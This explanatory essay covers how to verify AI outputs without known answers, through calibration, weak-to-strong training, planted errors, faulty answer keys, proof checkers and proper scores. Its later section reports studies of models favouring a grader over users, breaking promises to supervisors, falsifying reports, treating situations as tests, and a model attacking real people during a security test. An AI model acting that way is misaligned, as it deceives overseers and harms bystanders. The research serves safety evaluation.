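The same weakness appears outside AI safety. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, tested eleven leading models on research pitches from management studies in four tiers of quality, and the models barely did better than chance. Models that the researchers trained on journals' publication decisions did better than both the original eleven and human experts. But a model trained this way learns what journals accept, including their biases, just as a weather model trained on ERA5 learns ERA5's errors in storm intensity.

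Models also have trouble judging complete pieces of work. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks its staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades them by the standards it applies to people. In October 2026, the leading models averaged 65%, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard for employees. The models also preferred their own output to better human work.

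This preference is a problem when a model reviews its own answers, because the features that made it write an answer may also make the answer look good to it. A different model helps only to the extent that it makes different errors. Suppose two models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree in 68% of cases and are right in 94% of those. If they always make the same errors, they agree every time but are still right only 80% of the time. Similarly, one of the generators described earlier produced the same false pattern in every sample.

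### Correcting confidence without answers

Many AI models give a probability with their answer. Testing whether those probabilities are calibrated normally requires correct answers, but *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a second model can sometimes be used instead. The method starts with a capable model whose confidence is unreliable and a weaker reference model known to be calibrated.

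In their example, both models estimate the chance that an investment will double in value. The capable model gives 10% for half the investments and 70% for the other half, an average of 40%. The reference model gives 50% for all of them. Since the reference model is calibrated, half the investments must double, so the capable model's estimates are too low on average.

The method makes the smallest change that removes the contradiction. If the size of the change is measured by squared difference, the method raises both estimates by 10 points, to 20% and 80%. If the true chances are 30% and 70%, the mean squared error of the estimates falls from 0.02 to 0.01, even though the 70% estimate was exactly right before the change. The error falls by the same 0.01 for every pair of true chances that averages 50%.

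If the capable model had given 20% and 80% in the first place, the method would have had nothing to correct, because the average would match the reference. But the true chances could be 20% and 80%, 50% and 50%, or 80% and 20%. The coarse rainfall map has the same ambiguity. Kong and colleagues prove that a guaranteed improvement is possible only if the two models can't both be calibrated.

The method can also make estimates worse if the reference model is wrong. If only 40% of the investments double, the original estimates of 10% and 70% could be exactly right, and the correction would make both wrong by 10 points. Kong and colleagues calculate how the guarantee weakens as the reference becomes less reliable, and suggest testing the reference on a small set of known answers.

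The researchers tested the method on three families of small language models. Companies usually train a base model on large amounts of text and then train it further to follow instructions, which tends to make it more capable but overconfident. The researchers therefore used each base model as the reference for its instruction-trained version. On common multiple-choice tests, the method reduced the typical gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers by more than 40%. They could measure this improvement because the tests had known answers. On questions beyond human ability, nobody could tell whether the base model was still calibrated.

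### Supervisors that know less than the model

Weak-to-strong training takes its ground truth from questions that people can already answer, much as a perfect-model test takes it from a simulator. Researchers train a strong model on the answers of a weaker model, whose role stands in for that of a human supervising a more capable system. They then compare the strong model's answers with the true ones, which they kept out of its training.

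The usual score is the share of the performance gap recovered. Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 90% of the time if it were trained on the true answers. If the strong model reaches 80% after training on the weak model's answers, it has recovered 20 of the 30 points, for a score of 0.67. Researchers need true answers to measure the 90%, so they can't compute this score for the tasks they ultimately care about.

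Success in such a test may not transfer. According to Tokenfeed's *Claude crushed an alignment benchmark then flopped in the real world*, Anthropic had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 search for better ways to do this kind of training. They reached a nearly perfect score in five days, at a cost of $18,000. Despite that score, the improvement was not statistically significant when Anthropic applied the winning method to a production model, though a small gain may have gone undetected.

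The substitution also assumes that a weak model makes the same kinds of errors as a person. A weak model's errors may be scattered, so a strong model can learn to ignore them. But people often share misconceptions, which a strong model trained on their writing can learn to reproduce. Tests of rainfall networks on past weather were similarly weak evidence of how the networks would perform in a warmer climate.

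### Planting errors on purpose

Testers can also plant errors to measure how well a reviewer finds them. Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, compares this with calibrating a laboratory balance on a known weight. She wrote one sound set of results for a student experiment that makes adipic acid from cyclohexene, and five sets that each had a planted error. In July 2026, she gave each set to the free version of ChatGPT in a separate conversation. She first asked for a routine evaluation, then mentioned that a teaching assistant had found something wrong, and finally asked for a line-by-line check.

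The routine evaluation found three of the five errors. The other two turned up after a hint about the teaching assistant and a request to look again, but the experiment doesn't show which of these helped. The line-by-line check also found all five.

ChatGPT at first missed an error in which the student wrote a volume as 2.75 litres instead of 2.75 millilitres. It used the wrong volume, treated an ingredient other than cyclohexene as the one that ran out first, and calculated a yield of 51.2%. After the hint, it identified the wrong unit but gave the same yield for the corrected volume. The correct yield was about 55.5%, because the cyclohexene runs out first at that volume. A tester who checked only whether ChatGPT found the error would have recorded a success.

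The sound version shows that a suspicious reviewer can also doubt correct work. ChatGPT calculated the yield correctly throughout, but it raised doubts after the hint, and in the line-by-line check it called the melting point "almost too good". Without a sound version for comparison, a prompt that made the model object to everything would seem very good at finding errors.

Each version had only one run, and Lavinda graded the responses herself, knowing which errors she had planted. Five successes are also very few, since a reviewer that catches only 55% of errors would still find all five about 5% of the time.

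With more cases, testers could use planted errors to estimate how many real ones remain, but the estimate depends on how easy real errors are to find compared with planted ones, which the test doesn't measure. Suppose a reviewer finds 60% of the planted errors in a long report, along with 12 real ones. If the reviewer also finds 60% of real errors, the report originally contained about 20, and 8 are left. If the reviewer finds only 20% of real errors, it contained about 60, and 48 are left.

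This uncertainty grows with the difficulty of the task. People can plant only errors they understand, such as a wrong unit or a missing ingredient. An answer too difficult for its readers to check may contain errors that none of them would have thought to plant. The *HalluGen* detector showed a similar gap when it did worse on errors made by real restoration models than on inserted ones.

### When the answer key is wrong

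All of these tests assume that the known answers are right. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations collected from experts in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The questions include specific values so that each answer is a number, or a sequence of numbers, that is hard to guess. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems using web search and programming tools.

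At first, the researchers thought Astra had made several more mistakes. They went back to the experts and found subtle errors in the original solutions. Once the experts corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every such case.

A mismatch shows only that the model and the reference can't both be right. In weather forecasting, a disagreement between GraphCast and ERA5 over Ethiopia turned out to come from an error in ERA5. The physicists could settle their disagreements because a calculation contains everything needed to repeat it, but a radiologist who sees a difference between two scans of a patient can't tell from the images alone which is right.

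Errors in answer keys can be common. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) examined 98 expert-written physics questions on which an automatic grader had rejected a model's answers. The benchmark was at fault in 86 cases, the grader in four, and the model in eight. Removing the faulty questions raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score from 47% to 79%. In a second benchmark, on the physics of materials, 30 of the 50 questions were faulty, and correcting them raised the score from 61% to 87%.

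Testers who recheck only the mismatches will overestimate a model's accuracy. If the model's answer contains the same error as the answer key, it counts as correct and is not rechecked. Such a match is unlikely to happen by chance when the answer is a number that is hard to guess, but it could happen if both answers came from the same faulty formula. Some of the physicists had used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes shared errors more likely.

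The opposite mistake, trusting the model too readily, becomes more tempting as models improve. After an expert has been wrong in several disagreements with a model, it is easy to assume that the expert is wrong in the next one too. To avoid this, the expert has to find the faulty step in one of the two solutions rather than accept a persuasive explanation from the model.

Chandra and colleagues compared only the final numbers, so a model could have received credit for a right answer reached through a flawed derivation. They point out that First Proof, a similar challenge in mathematics, has people assess the proofs. That tests the reasoning, but it needs experts who can follow every step.

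### What a proof checker settles

In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can do much of the verification. A person or an AI model writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the checker tests whether each step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. It doesn't need a reference proof, and it works regardless of the proof's length or its author's skill. Chandra and colleagues list the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, among the important open problems that AI agents have solved. OpenAI published a formal proof of that result with its announcement.

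The program checks each step in place of an expert, but it can't check whether the formal statement matches what the author meant to prove. Suppose a treasurer wants a proof that a spending rule never leads to debt, and writes this as "budget minus spending is never negative". If the formal version uses Lean's natural numbers, which have no negatives, subtraction stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Lean will then accept a proof for any rule, including one that spends 5 from a budget of 3.

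A theorem can also have conditions that contradict each other. No object meets them, so any conclusion about such objects is formally true, and Lean will accept a proof of it. In both cases the proof is correct, but the theorem is useless.

Even a meaningful theorem may differ from the one a reader has in mind. OpenAI's proof shows that a fluid's speed can become infinite in the equations when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The version without an outside force is a separate claim, so someone has to read the formal statement to see which of the two it expresses.

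People can test a formal statement on cases they understand, much as Lavinda tested ChatGPT with known errors. If the treasurer asks Lean for the balance after spending 5 from a budget of 3, the answer of 0 reveals the problem. For a theorem with complicated conditions, a mathematician can ask for a proof that at least one familiar object meets them. Such tests take far less work than checking a long proof, but someone still has to think of the right case.

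Most questions people ask an AI system have no formal version. A program can check that a rainfall model solves its equations correctly, but not that the equations describe rain. Chandra and colleagues make a similar point about physics, where someone has to build a theory and choose a question worth asking before there is a calculation with a definite answer. In their experience, agents asked to propose new problems focus too much on details that physicists might find uninteresting. Chandra and colleagues have no measurements to support this, and other researchers' experience may differ.

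## Does a check still work once models are trained to pass it?

A proof that passes a proof checker is valid even if the model that wrote it was trained to pass that checker. Most other checks become weaker evidence when developers also use them to build the model. Developers use checks to test finished models, to choose among models, and as training objectives.

A final test gives the most independent evidence, because its result had no influence on the model. When a developer picks the best-scoring of several models, its lead may be partly luck. Suppose 20 models are equally good, and the choice of test days typically moves a score by 1 point in either direction. The best of the 20 will look about 1.9 points better than it is. Scoring it again on new days removes this advantage, but doesn't help if the check misses an error. A developer who chooses by power spectrum will prefer a model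 with sharp but misplaced storms to a slightly blurred one with the storms in the right place, however many days the test covers.

Training on a check makes this worse, because it adjusts a network's millions of parameters in whatever direction improves the score. A map of 128 × 128 values contains 8,190 waves whose crests can move without changing the spectrum. A network trained only on the spectrum could misplace all of those crests and still score perfectly, even on days it wasn't trained on. A tester would need a different check to find the error, just as a weather map guided by some stations has to be tested at others that were withheld.

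### Why some scores are safe to train on

A score is strictly proper if the true distribution gets a better expected score than every other distribution. The simplest example is the Brier score for a yes-or-no forecast, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't).

If the true chance is p and the forecast is q, the score is (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p. The expected score is therefore:

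p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecast has no effect on p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p, so any other forecast has a worse expected score. If the true chance of a storm is 80%, a forecast of 80% scores 0.16 on average, 100% scores 0.20 and 50% scores 0.25.

Absolute error lacks this property. If an event has the same 80% chance of happening, a forecast of 80% has an expected absolute error of 0.32, while a forecast of 100% has an expected error of 0.20. A network trained on absolute error would therefore learn to forecast 100% instead of 80%.

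The proof concerns expected scores, but a network trains on a limited number of outcomes. If it memorised them all, its Brier score on the training data would be a perfect 0. If it then forecast 100% on a random 80% of new days and 0% on the rest, its expected score would be 0.32, twice that of a constant 80% forecast. The true chance can also change. If it falls to 50% in a warmer climate, a network that still forecasts 80% scores 0.34 on average, while a 50% forecast would score 0.25. A proper score is a sound training objective when new data are like the training data, but testers still need withheld data to check whether training worked.

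### A downscaler trained on a proper score

*EnScale* (Schillinger, Samarin and colleagues, 2026) trains a climate downscaler this way. Its networks take daily fields from a global climate model on a 250 km grid and generate temperature, rain, wind and solar radiation at 128 × 128 points over Central Europe. The training objective is the energy score, which extends CRPS from single numbers to whole maps. The score is the average distance between a generated map and the true one, minus half the average distance between two generated maps.

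Unlike a CRPS computed point by point, the energy score depends on how rainfall in different places is related. Suppose the two halves of a square receive rainfall of either (2, 18) or (18, 2) with equal probability, and distance is the square root of the summed squared differences. A generator that draws these pairs correctly has an expected energy score of 5.7. One that draws 2 or 18 independently for each half scores 6.8, although its CRPS in each half is the same. One that always produces (10, 10) scores 11.3.

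The researchers also tested EnScale on the held-out years 2030–2039, using measures that were not part of its training. The power spectra were close to the reference, with slightly too much fine-scale power for rain and solar radiation. Rank histograms were nearly flat for the map average but not for the map maximum, which tended to be too low for rain and too high for the other three variables. Schillinger and colleagues explain that the energy score is more sensitive to some faults than to others. Among imperfect models, a slightly overconfident one can therefore score better than a calibrated but less sharp one.

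Another of these measures exposed an error that the training objective could not detect. The energy score is strictly proper for whatever it covers, but the original version of EnScale applied it to each day separately, so the relation between one day and the next had no effect on the score. The correlation between wind on consecutive days was 0.22 too low in the output. A second version, which also receives the previous day's fine field, reduced the shortfall to 0.02.

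Training on a score doesn't guarantee the best result on it either. A version of CorrDiff that draws fresh noise each day had a better energy score than EnScale for all four variables, although only EnScale was trained on that score. EnScale's main advantage was its shorter training time, 26 hours against 216 for CorrDiff.

Schillinger and colleagues write that they trained all the models until the "test loss" stopped improving, and they also used this loss to decide which inputs to include. They had set aside separate validation days, so they may mean the loss on those days. If they used the test years instead, those years influenced the models and are no longer a fully independent test.

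The team then gave EnScale input from two global climate models it had not trained on. For temperature, its CRPS was 1.52 and 1.53 °C, compared with 0.93 to 1.39 °C for the combinations of global and regional models it had trained on. Performance on the other variables did not decline in this way. All these tests used a regional simulation as the reference, so they can't detect the simulator's own errors.

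### When the target differs from the truth

A check can also have the wrong target. Abgaryan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Regularized Gradient Statistics Improve Generative Deep Learning Models of Super Resolution Microscopy*, use a "naturalness factor" that needs no reference image. It measures how brightness changes between neighbouring pixels and compares this with 23,613 photographs of natural scenes:

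naturalness = ½ (T₁ / 0.38) + ½ (T₂ / 0.14)

T₁ is larger when more of the brightness differences between neighbouring pixels are small, and T₂ is larger when more of the changes in those differences are small. The numbers 0.38 and 0.14 are the averages for the photographs, so a typical photograph scores 1 and a blurred image scores more. But an image whose two ratios are 1.5 and 0.5 would also score 1, although neither ratio is typical of the photographs.

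The naturalness factor can be useful for scoring finished images. Abgaryan and colleagues blurred a diffusion model's image of actin filaments, then restored its brightness range. Its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) against the real image improved from 17.6 to 20.2 dB, but its naturalness factor moved from 0.96 to 1.64, correctly indicating blur. The model had not been trained on the factor, so the result was independent evidence, though from a single image.

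The researchers then used the factor to alter the sharp training images so that their brightness differences resembled those in photographs, and trained the same kind of diffusion model on the results. For comparison, they applied the same alteration to the ordinary model's outputs. The table shows averages over 25 images of each structure.

| | Ordinary model | Outputs altered afterwards | Model trained on altered images |
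|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness, actin | 1.16 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Naturalness, microtubules | 1.45 | 1.06 | 1.08 |
| PSNR, actin | 24.2 dB | 23.0 dB | 20.7 dB |
| PSNR, microtubules | 23.7 dB | 21.2 dB | 19.5 dB |

Both procedures push the factor towards 1, so a value near 1 no longer shows that an image is good. The outputs altered afterwards scored well but contained false bright "bubbles" where filaments crossed. In one actin example, the real image had the worst factor, 2.32, compared with 1.61 for the ordinary model's output and 1.10 for the new model's. The order was the same in both microtubule examples.

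The evidence from outside the factor is mixed. The test images came from BioSR, a public collection that pairs blurred images with sharper ones of the same samples. The new model had the lowest PSNR, even though it was scored against altered versions of the sharp images, which it had been trained to reproduce. The researchers judged by eye that it showed detail at crossings that the ordinary model left out, and that this detail was closer to the real images. That may be a real improvement despite its lower PSNR, since PSNR can penalise sharp detail. A count of correct and false crossings by people who didn't know which model produced each image would be stronger evidence.

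The method destroyed fine structure in images of clathrin-coated pits, which look like small dots. Abgaryan and colleagues recommend it only for structures whose real images have a factor near 1. A microscopist needs sharp images of a structure to check whether it meets this condition, so the factor can't replace such images.

### Models that can represent their grader

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a grader scores highly. The grader may be a set of automatic tests or an AI judge, whose judgement can be poor. A model may learn to do either what its users want or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want.

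In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI test whether a model favours its grader or its users by changing what it believes each prefers. They train two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learns that the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and that users prefer single ones. The other learns the reverse. If the first copy uses double quotes in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the model favours the grader by 40 percentage points.

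The documents need to include opposing preferences because, if they described only the grader's preference, a model might conclude that users want the same thing and follow it in order to help them. The documents also never describe how AI models behave, so a model can't copy an example.

To validate the method, the team trained three models, each to please a different known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most tests. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The researchers think this model had learned its role poorly.

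They then applied the method to four stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader grew between the early and late stages, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The gap changed little when the documents set two of those other parties against each other, which makes it less likely that the later models had just become better at absorbing documents.

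Another experiment, on honesty, required the model to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to complete its task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Broke the promise | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early stage of training | 40% | 24% |
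| Late stage of training | 87% | 9% |

A tester who saw only the 9% figure would conclude that the late model usually keeps its promises. A second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify a report, showed the same pattern. The evidence comes from one training run and mostly short tasks, and the released o3 may behave differently. Training on the documents could also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend.

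Models can also treat a situation as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critique of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, cites figures from the company's automated audit. In 43% of the transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity suggested that it treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema argues that the company says little about how this changed the model's behaviour. Monitoring models in use is another way to catch bad behaviour, but *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports signs from pre-release tests that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

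Bad behaviour in a test remains informative even if the model thinks the test is a simulation. During a security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers count such behaviour as important evidence of a failure.

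### Where the comparison with imaging stops

If a tester withholds a station's readings from a downscaling network's training data and input, the network can't fit its map to them, and it produces the same map whether or not anyone later checks that station. A language model, however, may infer from the wording of a task that someone will grade it and behave differently as a result, even if the tester keeps the answer secret.

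Most written answers, such as research plans, also lack a known forward model, which is a formula for turning an answer back into the facts it should agree with. A fine rainfall map has one, since averaging the map gives a coarse value to compare with the input. A student can check the solution to an equation in a similar way, by substituting it back in.

Withheld outcomes can still be used to test even a model optimized only for its score. Suppose such a model forecasts next month's events and receives a Brier score once the outcomes are known. By the proof above, it gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually assigns to each event. This works only if the model can neither see nor influence the outcomes, and if the score depends on what happened rather than on a judge the model could persuade.

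Developers must also reward the average score, not just first place. If an event has an 80% chance of happening, a forecast of 100% scores better than the correct forecast 80% of the time. Over ten such independent events, forecasting 100% each time wins outright only about 11% of the time, so a ranking needs many questions.

The scored questions must also represent the rest of the model's work. A tester can save all the answers from ordinary use and pick some at random afterwards to score, so the model's answers can't depend on which ones are picked. This method covers only questions whose outcomes become known, so a good record on next month's events is weaker evidence about forecasts for ten years ahead.
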